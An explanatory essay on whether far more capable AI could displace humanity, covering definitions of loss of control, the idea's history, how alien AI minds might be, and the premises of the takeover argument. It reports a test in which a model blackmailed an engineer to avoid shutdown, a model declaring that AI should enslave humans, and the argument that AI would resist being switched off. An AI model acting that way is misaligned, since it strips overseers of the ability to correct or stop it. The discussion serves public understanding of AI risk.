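# Could far more capable non-human minds displace humanity, and how seriously is the possibility taken?

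## What is being claimed, and where the idea comes from

The displacement of humanity by artificial intelligence (AI) is a hypothetical future in which humans are no longer the species that decides what happens on Earth. People might die out or live on with no say in their fate. Some researchers think this could come within decades, others think it far-fetched, and a few would welcome it. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave a popular version of the idea in 2017, when he told the magazine WIRED that he feared AI "may replace humans altogether", as Galeon reported in *Stephen Hawking warns AI could replace humanity*. Hawking described an AI that would improve and copy itself, which he called "a new form of life that outperforms humans".

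Remarks like Hawking's run together three claims:

- Minds far more capable than human ones will exist.
- Those minds will be deeply unlike ours.
- Humanity will lose its place to them, or disappear.

Each claim needs its own argument. A machine could outthink everyone and still have fairly human motives, since it learned from human writing. A machine with very strange motives could still obey. And humanity could be displaced by minds much like its own, as people have often been displaced by other people.

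### Minds more capable than ours

An AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task is usually called a superintelligence. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as "any intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly all fields of interest. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) repeats this definition. Bostrom left open how anyone would build it and whether it would have conscious experience, in a passage that *AI as IA* (2025) reproduces. The definition covers only performance, so it doesn't specify how humanlike a superintelligence would be.

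Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), a group mostly at Google DeepMind, set a higher bar in *From AGI to ASI* by comparing the machine with large organisations of people instead of individuals. This is probably the better test for displacement, because states, companies and armies run the world, and a machine that could beat any one human at anything might still lose to a government. Genewein and colleagues also warn that "superintelligent" does not mean "omnipotent", since a system past their bar might still be unable to cure ageing or rearrange matter at will.

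Whether such systems will exist depends partly on computing power, and Genewein and colleagues estimate how fast it is growing. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Multiplying 1.5 by 2.5 by 3 gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year in "effective compute", meaning hardware adjusted for better algorithms. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

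How much the extra compute would improve AI is much less certain. If every equal step in ability requires several times as much compute as the last, exponential growth in compute yields only slow, linear progress. If AI systems speed up AI research, progress could accelerate instead. Genewein and colleagues leave both possibilities open, along with a plateau by the end of the decade. They also list what AI has already done, including producing hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch and porting a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks. None of this amounts to superintelligence, but it makes the prospect harder to dismiss than it was even a few years ago.

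### Losing control, losing power and dying out

Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its makers or users intend. A misaligned AI pursues something else, which need not be a disaster if people can retrain it or switch it off. Loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside human direction and people have no way to regain control.

Writers define loss of control differently. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, includes situations where people could regain control but only at extreme cost. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases where people passively cede control as well as cases where AI systems actively undermine it. Under that definition, a country that handed its courts and budgets to AI systems and then could not take them back would have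 lost control, even if the systems had done nothing to undermine it.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) criticizes much of this literature for never explaining what control is, and so never explaining what people would be losing. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also found that Chinese writing has no established definition of loss of control for AI. The ordinary Chinese word covers both a machine that stops following its rules or its users' wishes and people who lose control of the machine. The definition matters in practice because California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both expect developers to assess loss of control.

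Loss of control, disempowerment and extinction can each happen without the others, though they might turn out to be stages of one catastrophe. Disempowerment means people survive but permanently lose the ability to shape their future. Extinction means no humans remain alive.

People could lose control of an AI without being disempowered or killed. A program that copied itself from server to server faster than anyone could delete it would be permanently out of their control, but if it did little else, they would still run the world. Disempowerment is also possible without loss of control. A small ruling group could use perfectly obedient AI systems to shut everyone else out of power forever. Nearly all of humanity would lose its say, but this would be tyranny rather than displacement, because some humans would still decide. Extinction could also happen without loss of control if a government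 ordered an AI to design a pathogen, got exactly what it ordered, and killed everyone with it. The people in charge would keep their power until they died.

People could survive a permanent loss of control over AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) lists "complete marginalization of humanity" among the possible results.

Two further terms describe how AI might displace humanity. In a takeover, AI systems deliberately seize control. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture.

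### Five cases

Applying these definitions to particular futures shows where they give a clear answer and where they do not.

| Case | Humans alive at the end? | Have people lost control of AI? | Displacement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems kill everyone | No | Yes, unless people ordered it | Yes |
| People live comfortably but decide nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People stop having children and die out by choice | No | Not necessarily | Yes by the letter, but disputed |
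| Everyone becomes a digital copy of a human mind | Depends on what a human is | Not necessarily | Disputed |
| Enhanced humans outcompete the rest | Yes, if the enhanced still count | Not necessarily | Disputed |

The comfortable case still counts as displacement, even though many people might accept such a life and some might prefer it to the present one. They could agree with people who object to it that displacement had happened, while disagreeing about whether it was bad.

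Dying out by choice is harder to classify. Suppose machines do all the work and provide most of the company, and over a few centuries people have fewer and fewer children. Nobody kills anyone and no machine disobeys. When the last person dies, humanity no longer decides anything, so this fits the definition. One can object that a species that chooses to die out has decided its own future, not lost control of it. But each couple decides only about its own family, so billions of private choices could add up to a result that most of the choosers would have voted against. How freely they chose would also matter, since machines might have made human partners and children seem like hard work by comparison. Someone who sees no loss in people never being born will judge the case differently from someone who thinks humanity ought to continue.

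The disagreement over digital copies is about what a human being is. The roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that takes apart a conscious patient's brain slice by slice, simulating every neuron. If everyone underwent this, people who identify humanity with living bodies would call the result extinction, while those who identify it with memory and character would say that everyone had survived in a new form. People could also disagree about whether the copies feel anything. If they don't, they are excellent imitations, but no conscious beings are left among them. Measuring what the copies can do would not settle whether they are human or whether they feel.

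The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that a mind of fixed capacity could not live for thousands of years without repeating itself like a tape loop. He concluded that an immortal mind would have to grow, and he doubted that it would feel much fellowship with the person it had once been. So even someone who accepts that a copy is the same person at first may not accept it ten thousand years later.

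Vinge hoped that superhuman intelligence would come from something like human enhancement. He thought that if people could choose how it arrived, they would ask to become their own successors and to treat those who stayed unaltered kindly. One of his informal reviewers replied that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge partly agreed, saying that evolution has given people deadly habits of competition and that a creature built from scratch might be gentler. If the enhanced are still human, humanity is still in charge and the problem is extreme inequality among people. If they have changed too much to count as human, unaltered people have lost their place just as they would have if machines had taken it. No clear point separates the two cases, and the distinction might matter little to unaltered people.

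### From a newspaper letter to a public statement

Samuel Butler, an English writer living in New Zealand, set out most of the idea in June 1863 in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper The Press signed "Cellarius". Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* four years earlier, and Butler applied its theory to engines and clocks. He argued that usefulness to people drives the evolution of machines as natural selection drives that of animals, and so "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

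Butler pictured machines keeping people much as people keep horses and dogs, and treating them well because the machines would need people to build and repair them. The machines would gain power as people grew more dependent on them, without an uprising. He then called for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. His mock-solemn tone makes it hard to know how seriously he meant any of it.

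Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science, added the thinking machine that Butler's argument lacked. In 1951 he argued that such machines could learn and improve, that they would not die, and that they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Once they had begun to think, he wrote, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and people should at some stage expect them to take control. He also mentioned *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel into which Butler had worked his letter. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, credits Turing with the idea that machine takeover could quickly follow machine intelligence. In another remark from 1951, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), Turing said that even if people kept the machines subservient, say by cutting the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a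 species, feel greatly humbled".

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People quote that condition less often than the rest of the line.

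In the first sentence of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He was not mainly raising an alarm at the time, but he later came to think that "survival" in that sentence should be replaced with "extinction", according to a Roanoke College page on his work that draws on James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*.

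Computer scientists at the time disagreed about the risk. In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 of them in Britain and America. Müller and Bostrom report that, among those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by machines, about half called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, expected machines to match humans within forty years and saw what followed as inheritance, which he had reasons to welcome. His argument resembles Butler's, but Butler's humans were safe because machines depended on them. Moravec removed that dependence and so introduced the prospect of complete replacement. Human culture is already stored partly outside human bodies, in libraries and computers. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, they can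 pass culture from one generation to the next without people. Moravec called this a genetic takeover. In passages collected on the website organism.earth, he foresaw a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

Vinge told a symposium in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that the human era would end soon after it arrived. His possible successors to humanity also included computer networks that "wake up", people closely joined to computers, and biologically enhanced humans. He listed extinction among the bad outcomes, but suspected it might not be the most frightening. He thought nobody could predict much beyond the arrival of superhuman minds, because the old models would stop working.

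Most of the ideas in *Superintelligence* already existed when Bostrom published it in 2014. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, says the book is not deeply original but credits him with bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy body of ideas from the academic margins. That seems fair, and it was an important contribution. Bostrom compared humanity's position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and argued that catastrophe was a plausible default result of an intelligence explosion. He laid out the steps of his argument, so critics could now say which one was wrong.

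A one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no supporting argument, and its significance lay in who signed it. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), from the Center for AI Safety, the American non-profit that organised the statement, lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a preamble explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the organisers wanted to open up the subject.

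The sentence is so short that it also leaves out superintelligence and any account of how extinction would happen. Someone who feared only that terrorists would use AI to make a plague could have signed it sincerely. The signatures are good evidence that prominent researchers and executives took extinction seriously, but much weaker evidence that they expected other minds to replace humanity.

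## How unlike humans artificial minds would be

People who warn about AI often call it alien, but they don't always say in what respect. An artificial mind could differ from a human one in its physical make-up, its abilities, its values (what it ultimately tries to bring about) and its inner experience, if it has any. It could be strange in one of these ways and familiar in another. A faithful digital copy of someone's brain would run on chips and might still love that person's children. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) borrows an opposite case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man has an ordinary body and ordinary intelligence but one bizarre value. He cares nothing about pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday.

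Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, describes AI as both alien and familiar. MIT IMES's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2026) describes a lecture he gave in May 2026, and in November he was still warning of "alien beings" when he spoke to Kennedy (2026) for *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he said that AIs will "be like us". Hinton thinks that digital hardware gives AI powers no animal has, but that AI learns, and perhaps feels, much as we do.

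### Copies that pool what they learn

Hinton told the BBC in 2023 that the intelligence people were developing was "very different from the intelligence we have", as Fortune (2023) reported. He said the big difference was that it could be copied. A neural network is a web of simple connected units, and what it learns is stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the others. A digital computer stores those numbers exactly, so copying them to a second machine produces the same network. Brains can't be copied this way because each is wired differently, and what a brain has learned works only in its own wiring.

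Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, builds his argument on this difference. A company can run thousands of identical copies of a network at once and give each one different data. Each copy works out how its weights should change to improve its answers. The machines then average these changes and apply the average to every copy. If one copy's data call for raising a weight by 0.4 and another's call for lowering it by 0.2, both copies raise it by 0.1. The copies stay identical, and each has learned from data that only the other saw. Hinton calls such systems immortal because the same weights, and so what the network has learned, still exist elsewhere when a machine breaks down.

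People have to pass on knowledge by talking, writing and showing, and the learner has to rebuild it in a different brain. Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process". In an interview transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he estimates that a sentence carries roughly 100 bits of information, whereas copies of a network with a trillion weights can share trillions of bits each time they average their weights. Even at one bit per weight, a single exchange would carry as much information as ten billion sentences. Saying that many sentences, at one every five seconds without a break, would take nearly 1,600 years.

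That figure probably overstates the gap in useful knowledge. Many of the bits in a weight change are redundant or noise, and a short sentence can teach a great deal to a listener who already knows the subject. Hinton is also describing training. The copies that answer the public's questions afterwards usually run with fixed weights, so they don't pool what users tell them. Humanity as a whole also forgets less than any one person, since knowledge such as Newton's calculus survives the person who developed it. Genewein and colleagues make a fairer comparison, between AI and large organisations. AI still has an advantage there, because an organisation has to spend years training each new member, while a company can copy a trained network in minutes.

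The advantage comes from being digital, and an artificial mind could run on analog hardware instead. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026), a review of chips that compute with continuous physical quantities, explains that no two such chips are quite alike and that engineers can't set their weights perfectly. A network trained on one therefore can't simply be moved to another. Engineers call this mortal computation, a term Hinton coined in 2022. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes his explanation that such a computation "dies with the hardware". Analog chips could use far less power than digital ones, and if energy costs ever pushed AI onto them, AI would lose much of what Hinton finds alien about it.

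Digital minds might not be separate individuals. Bostrom suggests that advanced software agents could swap memories, download skills and rewrite their own personalities, until a population of them looked more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate people. There might be no good way to count the minds in it. Unlike most people, who want to go on living as themselves, such an agent might care little whether any particular copy survived, as long as something kept pursuing its goal.

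Hinton's argument is strongest on abilities. He says chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person because they pool what they learn, and he expects them to go beyond what people have written down. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports that Hinton compares them to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It first copied expert moves, then improved far beyond them by learning from games it generated itself. Hinton thinks language models can do something similar by reasoning from their beliefs to new conclusions and correcting themselves when the conclusions clash. MIT Sloan reported that he called it "quite conceivable that humanity is just a passing phase" in the evolution of intelligence. Whether that happens depends on what digital minds would want as well as on what they could do.

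### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any ultimate goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. An AI whose only goal was to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, could use all of these skills. Becoming more intelligent would make it better at counting, but wouldn't necessarily make it question whether counting sand was worthwhile.

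Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent machine might not act morally. Many people's first objection is that such a mind would discover what is right and do it. Bostrom draws on the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could know every moral truth and have no desire to act on it. Bostrom's argument still works if moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, because an agent might have a stronger opposing desire, or might plan very well without forming moral beliefs. It might also be built so differently from humans that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs or desires.

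One could still object that a sand-counting machine isn't really intelligent, because intelligence includes wisdom about what matters. Bostrom's definition excludes such wisdom, which partly settles the argument in advance. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a later defence, likewise avoids the word "ethics" and refers only to an agent's final goals. This seems fair when the subject is displacement, because a machine that outplans every government is dangerous whether or not we call it wise.

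Bostrom illustrates how unusual human values might be by describing humanity as one small cluster in a space of all possible minds. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but they are close neighbours in that space because their brains are nearly identical. Even an alien might be closer to us than an AI would be, because the alien would have evolved and so would probably care about food, injury or its young, while an AI need not care about any of them.

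The orthogonality thesis defeats the idea that intelligence will bring good values by itself, but it doesn't show that AI values will be alien. Bostrom himself says the thesis concerns what is logically possible. How likely alien values are depends on how people build AI, and engineers don't pick minds at random from the space of possibilities. Similarly, nearly every possible string of letters is gibberish, yet libraries are full of readable books because people wrote them to be read. Bostrom also made a more practical claim, that an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi forever, would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. That was a reasonable guess in 2012, but it looks weaker now that developers have built the most general AI systems by training them on human writing.

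### What human writing teaches

Today's chatbots first learn to predict vast amounts of text, most of it written by people. Developers then train them to behave like a particular character, usually a polite and helpful one. In his Nobel interview, Hinton compared this to bringing up a child, who learns mostly from the behaviour it sees. He also pointed out that the training text includes the diaries of serial killers.

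Louis Rosenberg, a pioneer of virtual and augmented reality, rejects the idea that human data will produce a humanlike mind. He argued in VentureBeat that engineers will build AI "to know humans, not to be human". The distinction is sound, since a good fraudster understands his victims very well without sharing their interests. But training a model to act as a kind character across millions of varied situations does more than give it facts about kindness, and nobody has shown at what point acting kind becomes being kind. The difference would matter most in situations unlike those in training, where a model that is kind and one that only acts kind could behave differently.

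Studies of models' choices and inner workings have found both similarities to human thinking and differences from it. In 2025 Changde Du and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences showed models three objects at a time, asked which was the odd one out, and used millions of answers to work out how the models sort things. People could make sense of most of the categories, and some of the patterns resembled activity in human brains. The same year, Anthropic's researchers traced how one of its Claude models added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, a human explanation it had learned separately from its own method.

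Values are harder to measure. Also in 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. The more capable models chose more consistently, as if they had settled preferences. Some of those preferences were troubling, since models valued lives differently depending on the country, and some ranked AI systems above some people. Humans also value some nationalities above others, so that preference doesn't show that models are unlike us. Forced choices between imaginary outcomes are also weak evidence of what a model would do in practice, because its answers can change with the wording.

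In a study published in Nature in 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model on thousands of examples of insecure computer code, written without any warning to the user. The model then gave malicious answers in conversations unrelated to code, sometimes declaring that AI should enslave humans. Its behavior was close to that of a villain in a human story, and nothing like that of Bostrom's sand counter. If this is typical, the danger in models trained on human text may come less from unimaginable goals than from the range of human characters they have learned, including bad ones.

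Hinton draws a similar lesson from a fictional test scenario from Anthropic, in which a model tried to blackmail an engineer who was going to switch it off. He said in the Digital Watch interview that nobody had trained the model to do this and that it had picked up the tactic from text on the internet. Blackmail is familiar human behavior, so the case counts against the idea that AI must be incomprehensible, but it doesn't make AI seem any safer.

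Some of what current models do fits neither "humanlike" nor "alien" very well. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes Hinton as saying that AIs' main concern at present is "to achieve whatever goal you give them". No person is like that, since even a devoted employee has a family, gets tired and wants to go home. A mind that took up any goal it was given would also be strange in a different way from Bostrom's sand counter, which has a goal of its own.

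AI minds may also become less humanlike. If Hinton is right that models will learn more from their own reasoning and less from human examples, as AlphaGo did, then today's models are a poor guide to the values of later ones. A model that learns by trial and error keeps whatever works, including things humans may never have written about. This seems to me the best reason to doubt that human training data will keep AI values human.

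### Descendants who differ from us

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people hold AI to a standard that their own distant descendants would fail. In essays from 2023 he described AIs as humanity's descendants, as Moravec had before him, because they come out of human culture and will inherit much of it. Human descendants would also become different from us. A devout farmer from 1600 would find much of modern life wicked, and people a thousand years from now, perhaps with redesigned bodies and brains, might horrify us just as much. Hanson concluded that much of the fear of AI is fear of a changed future, and that AI mainly makes the change come sooner.

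Hanson's point is hard to answer for anyone who would accept any future whose inhabitants had human ancestors. It's less troubling for someone who cares about particular things, such as kindness or family love, and would be sorry to see them vanish whether our successors were AIs or our own descendants. Shared biology has also limited how much people have changed so far. Like everyone now alive, the farmer from 1600 felt pain and grief and had once been a helpless baby. Hanson can reply that future technology will remove those limits, but he is then comparing AI with radically altered people, which gives no reason to think that ordinary descendants would become equally strange.

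The speed of change also matters. When values change over generations, the old bring up the young and argue with them, and both have time to adjust. With AI, people might have only a few years. Rosenberg calls the hope for a "digital descendant" with a human core wishful thinking. He and Hanson disagree partly about facts and partly about what makes something a descendant. Hanson can count a very strange AI as one because of its origin, while Rosenberg looks for resemblance to humans.

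### Inner experience

Hinton believes that AI is already conscious. He told Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* in 2026 that non-biological things can be "other beings like us". His evidence was that chatbots sometimes notice that researchers are testing them, and the researchers then write that the chatbot was "aware" of the test. He said that "aware" in everyday speech means conscious. In the abstract of his talk *Living with Alien Beings*, he argued that most people have a completely wrong theory of what subjective experience is.

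The inference from "aware" is weak. A burglar alarm is aware of an intruder in a loose sense, and few people think it feels anything. Big Technology notes that Hinton is an outlier in his field, and cites the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who compared believing in a chatbot's consciousness to believing in a convincing deepfake. Lichtenberg reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Hinton that developers are creating "interactive fiction" that predicts the language of real beings. Marcus has a good point about the evidence. A model trained on human writing would talk about feelings whether or not it had any, because people do. But for the same reason, its talk can't show that it has none. And since nobody knows which mechanisms produce experience, a different mechanism doesn't rule it out.

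If Hinton is right, AI is less alien than its hardware suggests, but on Marcus's view it may be stranger than any extraterrestrial, since it could discuss grief fluently without feeling anything. Either kind of system could displace people, because running an economy or an army requires competence and may not require feeling.

### An alien that people build

The historian Yuval Noah Harari told a London audience in 2023 that AI was "really like an alien intelligence" because it was not organic. *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat* (Taylor, 2023) reports his thought experiment that people would be terrified if they heard that an alien species would arrive in five years, and might cure cancer but would take away their power to control the world. Harari said AI was a similar arrival, coming from California. Hinton makes a similar comparison. According to Keen On's summary, he thinks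 people should be as concerned as if they had spotted an alien invasion fleet through a telescope.

Comparing AI to an alien mind helps counter complacency. Most people know AI as a pleasant product with a chat window, so it is easy to forget how large a change a more capable mind would be. Rosenberg warns that AI will present a friendly façade, smiling and laughing like us, and he is right that a warm manner is weak evidence of what a system will do once it has power. He also argues that a mind built here would be more dangerous than one from another planet, because it would know from the start how to read and influence people.

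He then takes the comparison too far. He expects the new mind to put its own interests first, as "every other intelligent species we know" does, while insisting that it will be unlike any creature on Earth. Those species are products of evolution, which favors self-interest. Hinton suggested in 2023 that digital minds might be less prone to war because they did not evolve. An AI could still protect itself as a means to some other goal. The case that such minds would take control starts from that separate argument and can't rest on a comparison with animals.

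The larger fault in the comparison is that aliens would arrive with their minds already made. People who saw a fleet coming could prepare for it, but they couldn't choose what its crew cared about or prevent those minds from being created. AI developers choose the training data and the character they reward, and they can decline to release a system or stop making it. They don't fully control the result, as Betley's experiment shows, but they have far more control than anyone would have over an invasion.

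Harari has since offered a better comparison. In *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), Digital Watch's record of his appearance at Davos, he told the story of Vortigern, a fifth-century British king who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight his enemies. The mercenaries won, liked the country and took it over. In this comparison, people bring in the newcomers themselves, for reasons that make sense at the time. But the mercenaries came with their own ambitions, which Vortigern had no part in forming.

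Most people have no say in whether or how companies build AI, so for them it arrives more or less from outside. Hinton told his New York audience in 2026 that developers could still make beings that care about us, but that almost nobody was putting much effort into it because companies were racing to make the smartest AI they could. He expected that race to produce "things that aren't nice beings towards us".

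## The argument that such minds would take control

The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the worry "the gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Millions of years ago the ancestors of gorillas gave rise, by accident, to the line that led to humans, and gorillas now survive only where humans let them. Few people wish gorillas any harm, but people clear the forests where gorillas live to get timber and farmland. Russell asked whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than themselves.

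Russell's gorilla comparison illustrates the danger he had in mind, but it isn't evidence that the danger is real. The philosopher Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers a version with chimpanzees and calls it "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled what happens to mice. A single human without tools or education would probably fare worse than a chimpanzee in many habitats, so human dominance may owe as much to culture and technology as to individual intelligence. People also choose how to train an AI and what to let it do, whereas the ancestors of gorillas did nothing to steer human evolution. Finally, the analogy provides no evidence about what more capable minds would want.

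Carlsmith's report and a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, try to supply what the analogy leaves out. Their arguments differ in detail, but both depend on five premises:

1. People will build AI far beyond human ability.
2. That AI will pursue goals over long periods.
3. Its goals will not reliably be ours.
4. Most goals give an AI reason to gain resources and to avoid being switched off.
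5. People will be unable to correct the AI in time.

Carlsmith thinks each step is uncertain and gives probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are close to certain that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will take over and everyone will die. The claim about death needs a further argument, since a takeover could leave people alive.

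### AI far beyond human ability

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. It pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which that chance falls to one half.

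METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is for people, and that models usually finish much faster. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

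The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that horizons on the original plot doubled every four months and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. At that rate, a 16-hour horizon would grow eightfold within a year, to 128 hours, or about three working weeks.

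The trend is more certain than any single horizon on it. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. As a result, the early part of METR's curve made progress look smoother than it was.

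The best objection to this premise is that tests measure what a computer can check, while taking over the world, or even designing a better AI, depends on judgment. METR's own results partly support this objection. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at evaluation design. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

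Work inside AI companies is also messier than METR's tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from real research at OpenAI and Google, using a stricter standard of 80% success. One extrapolation put the best models at 26.7 hours in September 2026, 133 times Naam's central estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's real work. The gap shrinks to 33 times when the estimates are for the same models. Some of it may exist because researchers sometimes give an agent a task that nobody could do, and a few of those make 80% success very hard to reach.

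AI agents are also getting better at real work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the increase may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. OpenAI's staff complained about the agents' research judgment, but they also said that an AI coding agent had helped produce key ideas behind their latest model.

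In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote in the International AI Safety Report that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. They called performance "jagged", because systems that had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions still struggled to count objects in an image, reason about physical space or recover from basic errors in long pieces of work. The half-hour figure is already out of date, but performance is still uneven. This matters for a takeover, which would need competence at many different things, including recovering from mistakes.

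None of this shows that AI far beyond human ability is impossible or even distant. Carlsmith's argument covers the period up to 2070, and he points out that human brains are far from any hard limit. They run on about 20 watts, their neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and they have to fit inside a skull. Naam's figures are a much stronger argument against superintelligence next year than within forty years.

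### Goals over long periods

A machine could be brilliant without trying to achieve anything. A program that predicts how proteins fold, for example, does excellent work without making plans. Carlsmith therefore confines his argument to systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand the world well enough to see how gaining power would help those plans.

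Carlsmith thinks there will be strong incentives to build such systems, because planning helps with so much of what people want done, but he gives a 20% chance that he is wrong. Collections of specialised programs might instead do most of the work without any overall planning.

That possibility looked more likely in 2021 than it does now. AI companies sell agents, which are models that take a goal and act on a computer until they reach it. The Rundown AI reports that in October 2026 the average OpenAI researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

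A subtler form of the objection still stands, because an agent can work on a task for a long time without having a long-range goal. It might spend a week repairing a program and have no goals for what happens afterwards. Hinton's remark that today's AIs mainly try to achieve whatever goal someone gives them describes such an agent.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that training for success produces something that behaves as if it wants things. A chess program defends its queen as stubbornly as any human player would, though it has no feelings about the queen. Training a model on long and difficult tasks rewards it for persisting and for finding ways round obstacles, and those habits are useful whatever the task is. This is convincing about persistence within a task but less convincing about goals that outlast the task, which the rest of the argument depends on. But customers will want AIs with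 lasting goals too, because running a company or defending a country is work with no set end.

### Goals that are not ours

The orthogonality thesis is that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal. But the argument that such machines would take control needs a stronger claim, that present methods are likely to give them the wrong goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares base that claim on how developers make AI. Developers adjust a model's weights until its behavior scores well, instead of writing its goals into it line by line, and they can't read its aims off the weights. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as growing an AI instead of crafting it. They compare training with evolution, which favored whatever helped human ancestors pass on their genes. People evolved a taste for sugar, which once led them to good food, but they later invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. Nobody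 could have guessed either invention from the fact that evolution favors reproduction, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's mature goals to be related to its training in some similarly indirect way.

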